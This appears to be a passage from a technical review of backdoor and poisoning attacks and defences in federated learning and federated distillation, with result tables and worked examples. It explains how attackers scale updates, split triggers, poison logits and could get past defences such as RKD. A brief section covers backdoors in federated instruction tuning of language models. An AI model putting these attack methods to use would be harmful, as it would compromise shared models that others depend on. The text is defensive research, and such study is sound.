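Zhu and colleagues used three attacks: Neurotoxin, a distributed attack that splits the trigger between clients, and constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker trains its model to look normal and then scales up the update. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

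| Dataset | Attack | No defence | BDPFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Constrain-and-scale | 53.24 / 93.03 | 2.19 / 92.61 |
| MNIST | Neurotoxin | 62.19 / 92.92 | 2.52 / 93.35 |
| MNIST | Distributed | 76.19 / 89.15 | 4.58 / 90.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constrain-and-scale | 58.52 / 91.24 | 1.47 / 91.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Neurotoxin | 65.88 / 90.93 | 2.93 / 91.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Distributed | 79.47 / 90.44 | 3.04 / 90.76 |
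| CIFAR-10 | Constrain-and-scale | 55.93 / 79.39 | 1.58 / 81.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurotoxin | 57.04 / 80.89 | 1.87 / 81.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distributed | 81.58 / 72.87 | 2.45 / 80.71 |

BDPFL reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in all nine cases and raised clean accuracy in eight of them. It also had a lower attack success rate than the four aggregation-based defences in the comparison. Two attacks designed for personalised federated learning also had little success against it. BapFL, which poisons only the layers that extract features, had a success rate of at most 2.14%. PFedBA, which optimises its trigger to fit the main task, had a success rate of 6.23% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% without a defence.

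The heatmaps account for only part of this. When Zhu and colleagues matched the raw outputs of each layer instead, the distributed attack succeeded 12.78% to 16.04% of the time, which is higher than with heatmaps but far below the 76% to 82% without a defence. They did not test exchanging predictions alone or exchanging in only one direction.

### Which model did the testers measure?

Zhu and colleagues do not say whether their attack success rates are for the private models or the global one. One of their stated goals is to preserve the global model's accuracy, and they describe the accuracy figures in one experiment as the global model's, which suggests they measured the global model throughout.

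If so, the results are surprisingly good. The server takes a plain weighted average of ten models each time. Three of them come from attackers, and the honest clients cannot remove the backdoor from those three beforehand. A well-chosen scaling factor would let the attackers replace the global model, however well the honest clients had cleaned their copies. The scaling may have been weak, since constrain-and-scale was the least successful of the three attacks even without a defence.

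Another experiment fits the private models better. Attack success fell when Zhu and colleagues raised $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ limits what the private model takes from the copy, as in the explanation, raising it should lower attack success on the private model. If $\gamma$ limits the correction of the copy, as in the formulas, raising it should make the copy's backdoor harder to remove. The effect on the global model is less clear, because cleaner private models could also be better teachers.

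If the figures describe private models, the defence may have had little effect on them. An honest client's private model trains on clean data and never receives averaged weights, so it might start without a backdoor. This could also explain why matching raw layer outputs worked fairly well in BDPFL but failed in the NAD experiments, where the student started with the backdoor. A private model trained alone on the same data would have been a useful control.

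### Correction in one direction

In FMDL and BDPFL, distillation from the private model to the client's copy of the global model can correct the copy, which may help to clean the global model. Only this direction is needed for security. Distillation from the copy to the private model makes the private model more accurate by passing on what other clients have learned, but it may also pass on a backdoor.

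Fed-NAD distils in only one direction, using the client's private teacher to purify the client's copy of the global model through neural attention distillation (NAD). The teacher itself learns only from the labels and continues from its own previous weights in each round, so it cannot pick up a backdoor from the copy.

Ma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them malicious. There was no server, so every client sent its model to all the others and averaged the models it received. In the "even" rows, all clients have the same mix of classes, while the "uneven" rows use $\alpha = 0.25$. Norm clipping limits the size of each update. The table gives attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

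| Data | Attack | FedAvg | Norm clipping | Fed-NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Data poisoning | 99.7 / 89.3 | 84.9 / 83.4 | 24.0 / 88.0 |
| Even | Neurotoxin | 99.7 / 90.2 | 71.8 / 83.8 | 27.1 / 89.1 |
| Uneven | Data poisoning | 98.3 / 96.7 | 77.1 / 95.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 |
| Uneven | Neurotoxin | 97.9 / 96.9 | 75.2 / 95.4 | 58.2 / 96.6 |

The reduction of 30% to 60% that Ma and colleagues claim applies only to evenly distributed data. With uneven data, Fed-NAD's attack success rate was just 3 and 17 percentage points below norm clipping's. Accuracy is probably higher in the uneven rows because each client is tested on its own mix of classes, and a client with only a few common classes has an easier task.

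Even in the best case, nearly a quarter of the attacks succeed. One likely reason is that the malicious clients put the backdoor back into the average every round, as in the linear example. The teacher is also weaker than it could be, because it learns only from its own client's data.

### An earlier model as the teacher

In *SPFL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023), each client uses a model it trained earlier as the teacher. In the first round, each client trains the initial model on its own data and saves the result before any averaging. An honest client's saved model therefore starts without a backdoor. In each later round, the saved model is the teacher and the new global model is the student. The client trains both, sends the student to the server and keeps the teacher for the next round.

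Liu and colleagues describe the teacher and student as the same model from different rounds. In their algorithm, however, the client never replaces the teacher with a later student, so the teacher is effectively a private model. A client that joins late would lose the advantage of a clean start, because both of its models may begin with the backdoor if it creates its teacher from the current global model.

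SPFL lies between one-way and mutual distillation. Teacher and student imitate each other's predictions, but only the student has a loss for imitating heatmaps:

$$L_S = L_{CE,S} + \beta_{KD}\, L_{KD,S} + \beta_{AT}\, L_{AT,S}$$

$$L_T = L_{CE,T} + \beta_{KD}\, L_{KD,T}$$

$L_{CE}$ is the label loss, $L_{KD}$ is the mismatch in predictions, and $L_{AT}$ is the distance between the heatmaps. The weights $\beta_{KD}$ and $\beta_{AT}$ grow steadily during training because both models make more mistakes early on and could pass them to each other. After training, a client averages the logits of its two models to make predictions.

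Liu and colleagues trained ten clients for 30 rounds on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10. The attacks included data poisoning, model replacement, distributed triggers and small changes chosen to avoid detection. The attack success rate against SPFL stayed around 10%, about the same as for a model without a backdoor. After a scaled attack, the rate rose by at most three percentage points and then fell. Under attack, SPFL's clean accuracy was up to four points higher than FedAvg's on MNIST and one to three points higher on CIFAR-10. Some of that gain may come from using two models for every prediction.

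These rates are averages over the clients' personalised models, not measurements of the global model. They stayed low even when nine of the ten clients were malicious. A plain average of nine backdoored models and one clean one would almost certainly have a working backdoor, so SPFL's protection applies to the honest clients that run it. Anyone who takes the global model from the server would need to purify it first.

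A further test shows that exchanging predictions does little to protect the student, which matches the linear example. Liu and colleagues removed the heatmap loss while five of the ten clients poisoned their data. Although the student was still imitating the teacher's predictions, its attack success rate rose to 100% on MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

Simple attention maps, which sum the absolute activations, also failed in this test. When they replaced heatmaps, attack success eventually passed 90% on both datasets. This does not contradict the earlier results for NAD, because the simple version in SPFL neither squares the activations nor normalises the maps. Li and colleagues consider normalisation essential, and when they normalised the maps without squaring the activations, BadNets' attack success rate fell to 6.89%.

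SPFL did better than Fed-NAD against more attackers, but mutual exchange may not be the reason, because the two methods also differ in their maps, the number of rounds and how clients make predictions. Liu and colleagues did not test SPFL with a teacher that learns only from labels.

### What does the second direction add?

Further evidence comes from *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), a defence for a single model trained in one place. It assumes that the defender controls the training but has a poisoned dataset, along with a small clean one. The defender first trains a network normally on the poisoned data, which produces an accurate network with a backdoor.

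The defender then trains a second network to imitate the first one's probabilities, leaving out the class given by each image's label. From a poisoned picture of a dog labelled "truck", the second network learns that "dog" is the most likely of the remaining classes. In the BadNets example, the true class was among the first network's top two choices for more than 80% of poisoned images. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 94.4% for the first network and 78.3% for the second, whose clean accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower.

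Finally, the two networks train on the clean data, learning from its labels and from each other. The second network imitates the first one's predictions, and the first imitates the second one's activations in every intermediate layer. The defender keeps the second network after training.

Huo and Wolter compared this with NAD, which passes attention maps in one direction only, and with plain fine-tuning. Each defence had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives attack success rate and clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over six attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and five on CIFAR-100.

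| Dataset | No defence | Fine-tuning | NAD | NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 / 91.1 | 13.2 / 84.4 | 12.0 / 86.9 | 3.3 / 88.0 |
| Traffic signs | 77.8 / 97.0 | 35.1 / 97.1 | 25.1 / 97.0 | 3.8 / 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.9 / 71.6 | 5.6 / 59.8 | 3.3 / 60.8 | 3.9 / 66.3 |

Attacks succeeded much less often after NT-ML than after NAD on two datasets. On CIFAR-100, the two were similarly secure, but NT-ML was 5.5 percentage points more accurate. Much of the difference on CIFAR-10 comes from one clean-label attack, which succeeded 44.9% of the time after NAD and 1.9% after NT-ML. In the second network, that attack's success rate had already fallen from 99.97% to 45.9% before mutual learning began, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the second direction of distillation from that of a better starting point.

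An honest client in a federation has no poisoned data for training NT-ML's second network, so it cannot copy the whole method. It does not need to, because its private model can start clean. The private model replaces the second network, and the client's copy of the global model replaces the first, which is accurate but may have a backdoor.

This comparison suggests sending different information in each direction. In NT-ML, predictions pass from the more heavily backdoored network to the cleaner one, while activations pass the other way. SPFL similarly never trains the private model to match the copy's heatmaps. This makes sense because a backdoored model's predictions on clean inputs should carry little information about the backdoor, but its inner layers may carry more. BDPFL's formulas, by contrast, fully expose the private model to the copy's heatmaps.

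The copy's predictions could also help with uneven data, where Fed-NAD did badly. A client with no pictures of horses cannot train a teacher to recognise them, but the copy's probabilities for "horse" on the client's other pictures contain some of the missing information. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise threes in a similar way. A private model might also learn a backdoor it has never seen in this way.

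## Is it safer for clients to exchange predictions than weights?

In mutual distillation, clients still send weights to the server, and a malicious client can scale its weights up. In federated distillation, clients share only their predictions on common reference data, so no client's weights are averaged into another's model. Whether this stops backdoors is less certain, because most of the evidence is about attacks that lower accuracy.

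### The exchange step by step

Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, wanted organisations such as hospitals to learn from each other while each designs its own model. The clients need shared reference data because, as *Personalized Federated Learning for Intelligent IoT Applications* (2020) explains, a teacher's and a student's outputs are comparable only on the same inputs. In FedMD, the reference data are public and labelled. Each client first trains its model on them, then on its own data. After that, every round has five steps:

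1. Each client runs its model on the reference data and sends the server a score for every class.
2. The server averages the clients' scores for each example.
3. The clients download the averages.
4. Each client trains its model to match the averages on the reference data.
5. Each client trains for a few more passes on its own data.

Each client keeps the model it designed, and there is no global model. Li and Wang tested ten clients, none of them malicious, with ten different networks. In one test, the reference data were CIFAR-10 images and each client held a small part of CIFAR-100. To save bandwidth, the server picked 5,000 reference images at random in each round. On average, the clients gained 20% in accuracy over what they could achieve alone.

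### How far can one client move the average?

Suppose ten clients send probabilities and the server takes a plain average. If one client replaces its honest probability $p$ for some class with a false value $q$, the average changes by

$$\frac{q - p}{10}$$

If a server averages the predictions of ten clients, an attacker who controls one client can change each averaged probability by at most 0.1, because every prediction lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can't get around this limit by scaling up its predictions, since the server can reject any value above 1. In federated averaging, one client among ten could replace the whole global model by multiplying its update by ten.

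The limit works best on examples that honest clients find easy. If nine honest clients give a stop sign probabilities of 0.80 for "stop" and 0.20 for "speed limit", and one attacker gives "speed limit" a probability of 1, the averages are 0.72 and 0.28. If the honest clients are unsure and give 0.55 and 0.45, the averages are 0.495 and 0.505, and the attacker's class wins. When a share $\alpha$ of the clients puts full probability on one class, that class wins if the honest clients' average probability for their top class exceeds their average for the attacker's class by less than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.11 for one attacker in ten clients.

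The limit of 0.1 also applies only to a single round. Honest clients train on the shifted averages and may carry part of the shift into their next predictions, so an attacker's influence can build up over several rounds. Training on their own data counteracts the shift.

Logits have no such limit, which is why two poisoned teachers could outweigh three honest ones in the earlier stop-sign example. FedMD's clients nevertheless exchange logits. Li and Wang mention softmax probabilities as an alternative and expect little difference, which is reasonable when every client is honest. If some clients are attackers, their influence on the average is unbounded unless the server converts each client's logits to probabilities before averaging.

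### Cronus

*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) adapts the exchange of predictions to resist attackers. Clients first train alone, then share their predicted probabilities on unlabelled reference data. Each client then trains on the combined predictions and its own labelled data.

Instead of taking a plain average, the server filters the clients' predictions for each reference example. It finds the direction in which they vary most and removes the clients farthest from the mean along that direction, then repeats both steps once and averages the remaining predictions. The idea is that malicious clients can move the mean only by pushing the same way, which increases the variation in that direction.

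Chang and colleagues argue that such rules work far better on predictions than on weights because predictions have far fewer dimensions. An attacker who changes each of 2.7 million weights by just 0.001 moves the model a distance of $0.001 \times \sqrt{2{,}700{,}000} \approx 1.6$, although no single change looks unusual. Changing each of ten class probabilities by the same amount moves the prediction only about 0.003. Honest models also agree more closely in their predictions than in their weights, so false predictions stand out more.

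This argument treats each reference example separately. With 10,000 examples and ten classes, a client controls 100,000 numbers, and a filter that checks one example at a time can miss small changes that follow a pattern across many examples.

Chang and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 test with 16 honest clients and added as many malicious ones as each rule is claimed to tolerate, or one for FedAvg. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the most damaging attack on each method.

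| Method | Malicious clients | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1 | 88.4 | 11.3 |
| Median of weights | 15 | 89.1 | 15.1 |
| Krum | 13 | 84.5 | 18.0 |
| Bulyan | 4 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Cronus | 15 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Cronus lost only two percentage points when almost half of its clients were malicious. It was about eight points less accurate than FedAvg when nobody attacked, but clients that trained alone reached 66.8%, so collaborating improved accuracy even under attack. Bulyan came close to Cronus on CIFAR-10, but it faced far fewer attackers. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Bulyan fell from 94.5% to 15.5%, while Cronus fell from 91.1% to 89.8%.

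The attacks used to test Cronus may make it look more robust than it is. Most were designed to corrupt weights, and the others trained a model on wrong labels. Chang and colleagues also concentrated on attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors.

### Byzantine clients

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studied the exchange of predictions with a plain average, without the filter, which helps separate the protection that comes from exchanging predictions from the protection that comes from the filter. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, including false predictions coordinated with other clients.

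In FedDistill, Roux and colleagues' scheme, the server sends a model to the clients, which train it on their own data and return class probabilities for unlabelled public data. In every round, the server averages these probabilities and uses them to train a model from new random weights. Roux and colleagues restart the model because inaccurate early predictions would otherwise harm it permanently. The restart also prevents the server's model from inheriting a backdoor from its old weights.

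Their theoretical result compares training on all clients' predictions with training on the honest ones alone. If $\bar{Y}_H$ is the average honest prediction and $\bar{Y}_B$ the average Byzantine one, the server trains on

$$\bar{Y} = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{Y}_H + \alpha\,\bar{Y}_B$$

For the usual loss functions, the gradient depends linearly on the target, so the attackers can change it only by a limited amount:

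$$\left\| \nabla_w L(w, \bar{Y}_H) - \nabla_w L(w, \bar{Y}) \right\| \le C\alpha \left\| \bar{Y}_H - \bar{Y}_B \right\| \le \sqrt{2}\,C\alpha$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is the greatest possible distance between two probability vectors, which occurs when each assigns all its probability to a different class. When training stops where the gradient is zero, the gradient for the honest predictions is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,C\alpha$, which is proportional to the share of attackers.

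The theorem does not guarantee any particular accuracy. The constant $C$ depends on the network and the data and may be large. A small gradient also does not ensure that the model's predictions are nearly right. The loss is computed only on the public data, so if no public example contains the trigger, the theorem does not limit how the model responds to it.

Roux and colleagues tested 20 clients with similar data on CINIC-10. FedAvg collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise as weights. FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when 45% of the clients sent false labels, using a shared random label for each image. The comparison somewhat favours FedDistill, since even a simple filter should catch weights made of noise. Random labels are also a weak attack because they push similar images towards different classes, so the errors largely cancel out during training.

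### Attacks designed for predictions

Malicious clients do more damage when their errors are consistent. Roux and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind. In the first, malicious clients put all their probability on the class to which honest clients give the lowest probability. In the second, they choose the class least similar to the honest clients' top prediction, such as "dog" for a picture of a ship. Both attacks require malicious clients to see the honest predictions before sending their own. The second also uses a pretrained model to judge similarity, which Roux and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

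With nine malicious clients out of 20, the threshold $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is 0.82, so the attackers can win on any image where the honest clients' lead is smaller than that. The table gives the server's accuracy on CINIC-10 in per cent.

| Attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus filter | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Least likely class | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
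| Least similar class | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. Roux and colleagues use it because taking the ordinary median for each class separately can give probabilities that do not add up to 1.

Cronus's filter lost 14 percentage points to the strongest attack, whereas Chang and colleagues measured a loss of two points on CIFAR-10. The setups differ, but the gap suggests that Cronus looked so secure partly because nobody had yet designed attacks for it.

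ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, judges each client on all the reference data and remembers the result. It measures how far a client's predictions lie from the others along the direction of greatest variation, adds these distances into a score $\sigma_i$, and updates the client's weight in the average:

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i \exp(-\sigma_i)$$

If an honest client scores 0.5 in every round and a malicious one scores 2, their weights after three rounds are $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$ and $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$, so the honest client counts 90 times as much. The server must know which client sent which predictions, so it cannot use secure aggregation. The extra computation takes only 0.08 seconds per round for 100,000 images with ten classes.

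Malicious clients can respond by keeping their predictions within the range of the honest ones. This weakens both attacks but makes them harder to detect, and it lowered ExpGuard's accuracy to about 73%. A plain average did slightly better than ExpGuard against disguised attacks, but its accuracy fell to 45.9% against an undisguised one. ExpGuard is therefore safer when the server's operator does not know which kind of attack to expect.

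### Logit poisoning

Attackers can do much more with logits. In *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients train normally but upload altered logits that assigned high confidence to wrong classes. They tested 50 clients under two schemes, FD and FedCache, in which clients share outputs on their own data instead of a common reference set. The table gives the average CIFAR-10 accuracy of all clients in per cent.

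| Scheme | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD | 56.1 | 52.6 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| FedCache | 53.0 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 26.9 |

Cruder attacks that sent random values or zeros barely changed accuracy, as did an earlier attack by the same group, so a scheme that withstands these attacks can still be fragile. Accuracy fell further when the malicious clients sent larger values, as expected, since logits have no upper limit.

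Tang and colleagues did not test any defences. They call the attack stealthy because the attackers' models resemble those of honest clients, but in federated distillation the server receives logits instead of models. The attackers' altered logits may look quite different from those of honest clients.

Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, tested another attack of this kind on MNIST. With 30% malicious clients, it substantially reduced accuracy in FedMD and in DS-FL, a related scheme that sharpens the averaged predictions. DS-FL was more resistant at 10% and 20%. FedDF resisted all the attacks well, but its clients send weights, so they cannot simply upload false logits. This resistance does not protect against manipulated weights.

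Yu and colleagues also propose a defence that they report resists various poisoning attacks. The server averages each client's logits for every class, groups clients with similar averages and assumes the largest group is honest. It then weights each client by the cosine similarity between its averages and those of this group. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so a client that multiplied otherwise normal logits by ten would keep its weight and have ten times the influence. Converting each client's logits to probabilities first would prevent this.

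### Backdoors without shared weights

Unlike a backdoor, all of these attacks lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, where testers can notice the damage. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, for instance, the share of cat pictures that models labelled as deer rose from 10% to 21%.

A defence against logit poisoning may therefore do nothing against backdoors, and vice versa. ExpGuard and Cronus remove clients that disagree with the rest on the reference data, but a client with a backdoored model can agree with the others on clean examples and keep its full weight in the aggregation, as it could in FedRAD. Using reference data without triggers helps against backdoors but does nothing against logit poisoning.

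The no-trigger argument is stronger when clients exchange predictions than when the server averages weights. Like the new student in the linear sign classifier, an honest client starts with $w_2 = 0$, and $w_2$ stays at zero whatever predictions the attacker sends for clean signs. A simple yellow-square backdoor that succeeds under FedAvg should therefore fail.

Even so, *Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026) reports a successful backdoor attack, FD-DBA, which manipulates logits and spreads optimised triggers over several malicious clients. The reported success rates are high whether data is split evenly or unevenly across clients, and whether or not the clients use the same network. The attack preserves clean accuracy and survives robust aggregation. The paper describes FD-DBA as the first backdoor attack aimed at federated distillation,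 so Cronus and ExpGuard were designed before anyone had tried one.

One possible explanation is that an optimised trigger can use features that also occur faintly in clean images. The reference data then contain traces of the trigger even if nobody has poisoned them, and the limit of 0.1 may not help. Suppose some clean stop signs in the reference data have a trace of yellow, with $x_2 = 0.1$. Nine honest clients give them a probability of 0.12 for "speed limit", and the attacker gives 1. The average is 0.21, so the signs still count as stop signs. But a student that matches this average exactly, while keeping $w_1 = 2$, learns $w_2 \approx 6.6$. A stop sign with the full yellow square then scores −2 + 6.6 = 4.6, and the student classifies it as a speed limit.

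The attacker never changed the most likely class of any reference example. Cronus or ExpGuard might catch a client that sends such an extreme probability, but several malicious clients could each send a less extreme one. Honest clients could undo some of the damage by training on their own signs, if some of them also have traces of yellow.

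## How many clients must be honest, and how alike must their data be?

Defences in federated learning usually assume an honest majority. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which looks for malicious clients during aggregation, assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. *ProtegoFed* (2026) notes that most defences work only if fewer than half the clients have poisoned data. Some distillation defences have the same limit, while others are claimed to work even when most clients are malicious.

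MultiKD averages the attention maps of all its teachers, so malicious teachers must be few enough in each round that the average stays close to the honest maps. FedRAD takes the median of the teachers' logits, which requires an honest majority among them. RKD needs a cluster of honest models that are closer in direction to the current global model than the malicious models are. Most of the models in that cluster must be honest, or RKD's later median step will fail.

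SPFL and BDPFL place no requirements on other clients. Zhu and colleagues require only that an honest client follow the BDPFL procedure on its own data. However, each client can count on protection only for its own models.

### Majorities in a single round

An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round, because the server often uses only some of the clients. In MultiKD's experiments, it drew five of the ten at random. If four of the ten are malicious, they form a majority whenever the server draws three or four of them:

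$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{6}{2} + \binom{4}{4}\binom{6}{1}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{60 + 6}{252} \approx 26\%$$

If four of the ten clients are malicious and the server draws five at random as teachers each round, the malicious clients have a 26% chance of being the majority in any one round and about a 95% chance of being the majority at least once in ten rounds. A later round with mostly honest teachers might repair the damage, but not if the malicious majority comes in the last round. With three malicious clients, the chance per round falls to 8% (21 of the 252 possible draws), and with two it is zero. The server could also avoid the problem by using all ten clients every round.

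Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server should sample. Let $\beta$ be the malicious share of all clients and $T$ the number of rounds. To keep malicious clients in the minority in every round with probability $p$, it is enough to sample

$$\hat{n} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{D(1/2,\, \beta)} \right\rceil + 2$$

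clients, where $D(1/2, \beta)$ is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches one half, the coins become alike, the divergence approaches zero and the required sample grows without limit. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the server needs 26 clients per round if 10% are malicious, 57 if 20% are, and about 600 if 40% are. If the federation is smaller than that, the server should use everyone. The formula only counts clients, so it applies to teachers as well as to updates.

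In practice, sampling fewer clients than the formula gives may be enough. Allouah and colleagues trained a model with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, using a robust aggregation rule. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the formula's number. Their attacks aimed to disrupt training, not to plant backdoors.

BDPFL's main tests leave out the risk of an unlucky draw, because exactly three of the ten clients in every round were malicious.

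### RKD with a malicious majority

Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD with 30 clients, of which 6, 12 or 18 were malicious. They report that it kept attack success low and accuracy high at all three levels against five kinds of attack.

RKD can work with 18 malicious clients and only 12 honest ones because the server chooses the benign cluster by its similarity to the current global model, not by its size. RKD therefore relies on the global model instead of an honest majority to judge clients, which is a problem if that model already has a backdoor.

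In the linear sign classifier, a clean global model might have the weights (2, 0), where the second weight is the one on the yellow square. An honest client returns (2.2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1.00 to the global model. A malicious client returns (2, 5), which has a similarity of 0.37, so the server correctly keeps the honest model.

Suppose the global model is already at (2, 5). In a deep network, training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so let the honest client return (2.2, 4). Its similarity to the global model is 0.993, and would be lower if it weakened the backdoor more. A malicious client can send the global model back unchanged, with a similarity of 1. If the clustering separates the two groups, the server keeps the malicious models and rejects the honest ones. The main version of RKD would then also exclude the honest clients from the new global model.

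This could happen if a server adopts RKD partway through training, if it starts from a downloaded model that has a backdoor, or if attackers get past the filters early on. The first round is especially risky if training starts from random weights, because these contain no information about which clients are honest. Similarity then measures only how little a client has changed the direction of the weights, so a client that barely trains gets the highest score. Alharbi and colleagues report no test that starts from a poisoned global model.

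### SPFL with nine attackers out of ten

Liu and colleagues claim that SPFL keeps the attack success rate within 3% of a clean model's, even when all clients but one are malicious. This claim combines results from different tests. The attack success rate rose by three percentage points in tests where attackers scaled their updates, but those tests had at most six malicious clients. In the tests with nine malicious clients, the attackers did not scale their updates.

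SPFL was also tested on MNIST with zero to nine malicious clients using plain data poisoning. One attacker was enough to defeat federated averaging. When the server used an approximate geometric median of the client models, attack success rose sharply once more than 30% of the clients were malicious. When it used the median of each weight, attack success rose slowly until half of the clients were malicious, then jumped. There was no such jump with SPFL, because no number of attackers can overwrite an honest client's private teacher.

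With nine attackers, the average over personalised models must cover only the one honest client, because including the malicious clients' own models would push it to about 90%. This client has no other honest clients to learn from, but the attackers' models still contain useful knowledge, since more than two thirds of the images in their training batches were clean.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients. Without a defence, a larger share raised attack success and lowered accuracy. They report that BDPFL limited both effects, while the aggregation-based defences had trouble with the larger shares.

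### Malicious clients and poisoned data

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of data that each malicious client poisons, from 10% to 90%, but not the share of clients that are malicious. They found that MultiKD generally kept attack success low. If one of ten equal clients poisons 90% of its data, 9% of all the training data are poisoned, but nine of the ten potential teachers are honest. If four of the ten each poison 10%, only 4% of the data are poisoned, but malicious teachers have a majority in 26% of rounds.

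The experiment therefore does not show how many malicious teachers MultiKD can tolerate. It also used the Subgraph attack on NCI1, and that attack may not have planted a working backdoor even without a defence.

Poisoned data can also reach honest clients, for example if a hospital trains on images that someone else has altered. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studied this problem in language models that clients jointly train to follow instructions. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequency components of updates, kept attack success close to zero when most clients were clean. They failed when many clients each had a few poisoned examples, because every update then looked normal.

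*ProtegoFed* looks for poisoned examples instead of malicious clients. It reports finding 92% to 100% of them and reducing attack success almost to zero. Partly poisoned clients can then still contribute their clean data, which is lost when a server rejects their whole update.

Hidden poisoned data is a particular danger for SPFL and BDPFL because the private model learns from the client's own labels. If some of those labels are poisoned, the private model can learn the backdoor directly and teach it to the client's copy of the global model, so even a client that follows the protocol can spread a backdoor.

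### Why rare data can look like an attack

Suppose ten clients train a sign classifier, and only one works in a region with reindeer-warning signs. Training raises the weight that detects a reindeer from 0 to 5 in that client's model, while it stays at 0 in the other nine. A malicious client raises the weight on the yellow square that triggers its backdoor from 0 to 5. Each client has changed a weight that no other client changed, and the server cannot see the training images that caused either change.

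If the server takes the median of each weight, it reduces both changes to 0. This removes the backdoor, but it also leaves the global model unable to recognise reindeer signs. A plain average would keep a tenth of each change.

The table gives the error rates, in per cent, that Sturluson and colleagues measured on MNIST with 30 clients. The first three columns of results have no attackers. In the last column, ten clients label all their data as 0. Multi-Krum averages the updates closest to the others.

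| Method | Even data | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.1$, ten attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5.2 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 38.1 |
| Median of weights | 5.3 | 6.4 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.7 | 7.6 | 40.9 | 60.8 |
| FedDF with median logits | 5.5 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 16.7 |
| FedRAD | 5.3 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 13.1 |

In this experiment, $\alpha$ controls how unevenly the examples of each digit are divided among the 30 clients. At $\alpha = 0.1$, taking the median of the clients' weights ruined the model even with no attacker. Two random images of the same digit come from the same client 27.5% of the time, as if only three or four clients shared that digit equally. Most clients have few or no examples of it, and the median reflects their weights.

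The median of the logits did not have this problem, probably because honest clients' predictions differ less than their weights. But uneven data still made attacks more damaging. With ten attackers, FedRAD's error rate rose from 5.9% on evenly divided data to 13.1% at $\alpha = 0.1$. The test did not include backdoors.

Allouah and colleagues proved a result that connects the number of attackers with differences between honest clients. For a good robust aggregation rule, training leaves an error proportional to

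$$\frac{\hat{b}}{\hat{n}} \left( \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2 \right)$$

where $\hat{b}$ is the number of malicious clients that the rule allows for among the $\hat{n}$ sampled. $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in honest clients' gradients, $K$ is the number of training steps each client takes per round, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' average gradients differ. More rounds do not remove this error. More steps per round reduce the noise term but not $\zeta^2$.

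The two factors multiply, so a federation with similar clients can tolerate more attackers than one with very different clients. The result applies to aggregation rules, not distillation, and it concerns how well the model trains overall, so it sets no limit on attack success. Allouah and colleagues also warn that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives. A server that rejects honest clients by mistake loses data that the other clients cannot supply.

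### Distillation with uneven data

Zhang and colleagues tested MultiKD on unevenly divided graphs. The table gives attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | MultiKD |
|---|---|---|
| Subgraph | 37.39 / 63.67 | 9.69 / 63.22 |
| UGBA | 66.48 / 65.72 | 1.03 / 59.46 |
| Motif | 47.19 / 63.82 | 8.58 / 60.10 |
| Opt-GDBA | 70.85 / 64.90 | 0.51 / 60.04 |

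MultiKD still reduced attack success substantially, but clean accuracy fell in all four cases. With evenly divided data, clean accuracy had risen in 11 of 16 cases. Under UGBA, it fell by 6.3 percentage points, which is more than the 5% limit claimed in the abstract. Two of the attack success rates also exceed the abstract's 8% limit.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that client models disagree more when their data differ, which makes the distilled knowledge less consistent. This fits MultiKD's design, which gives a teacher that has seen few graphs of a class as much weight as one that has seen many. They do not say which dataset they used or how unevenly they divided it, so their result is hard to compare with others.

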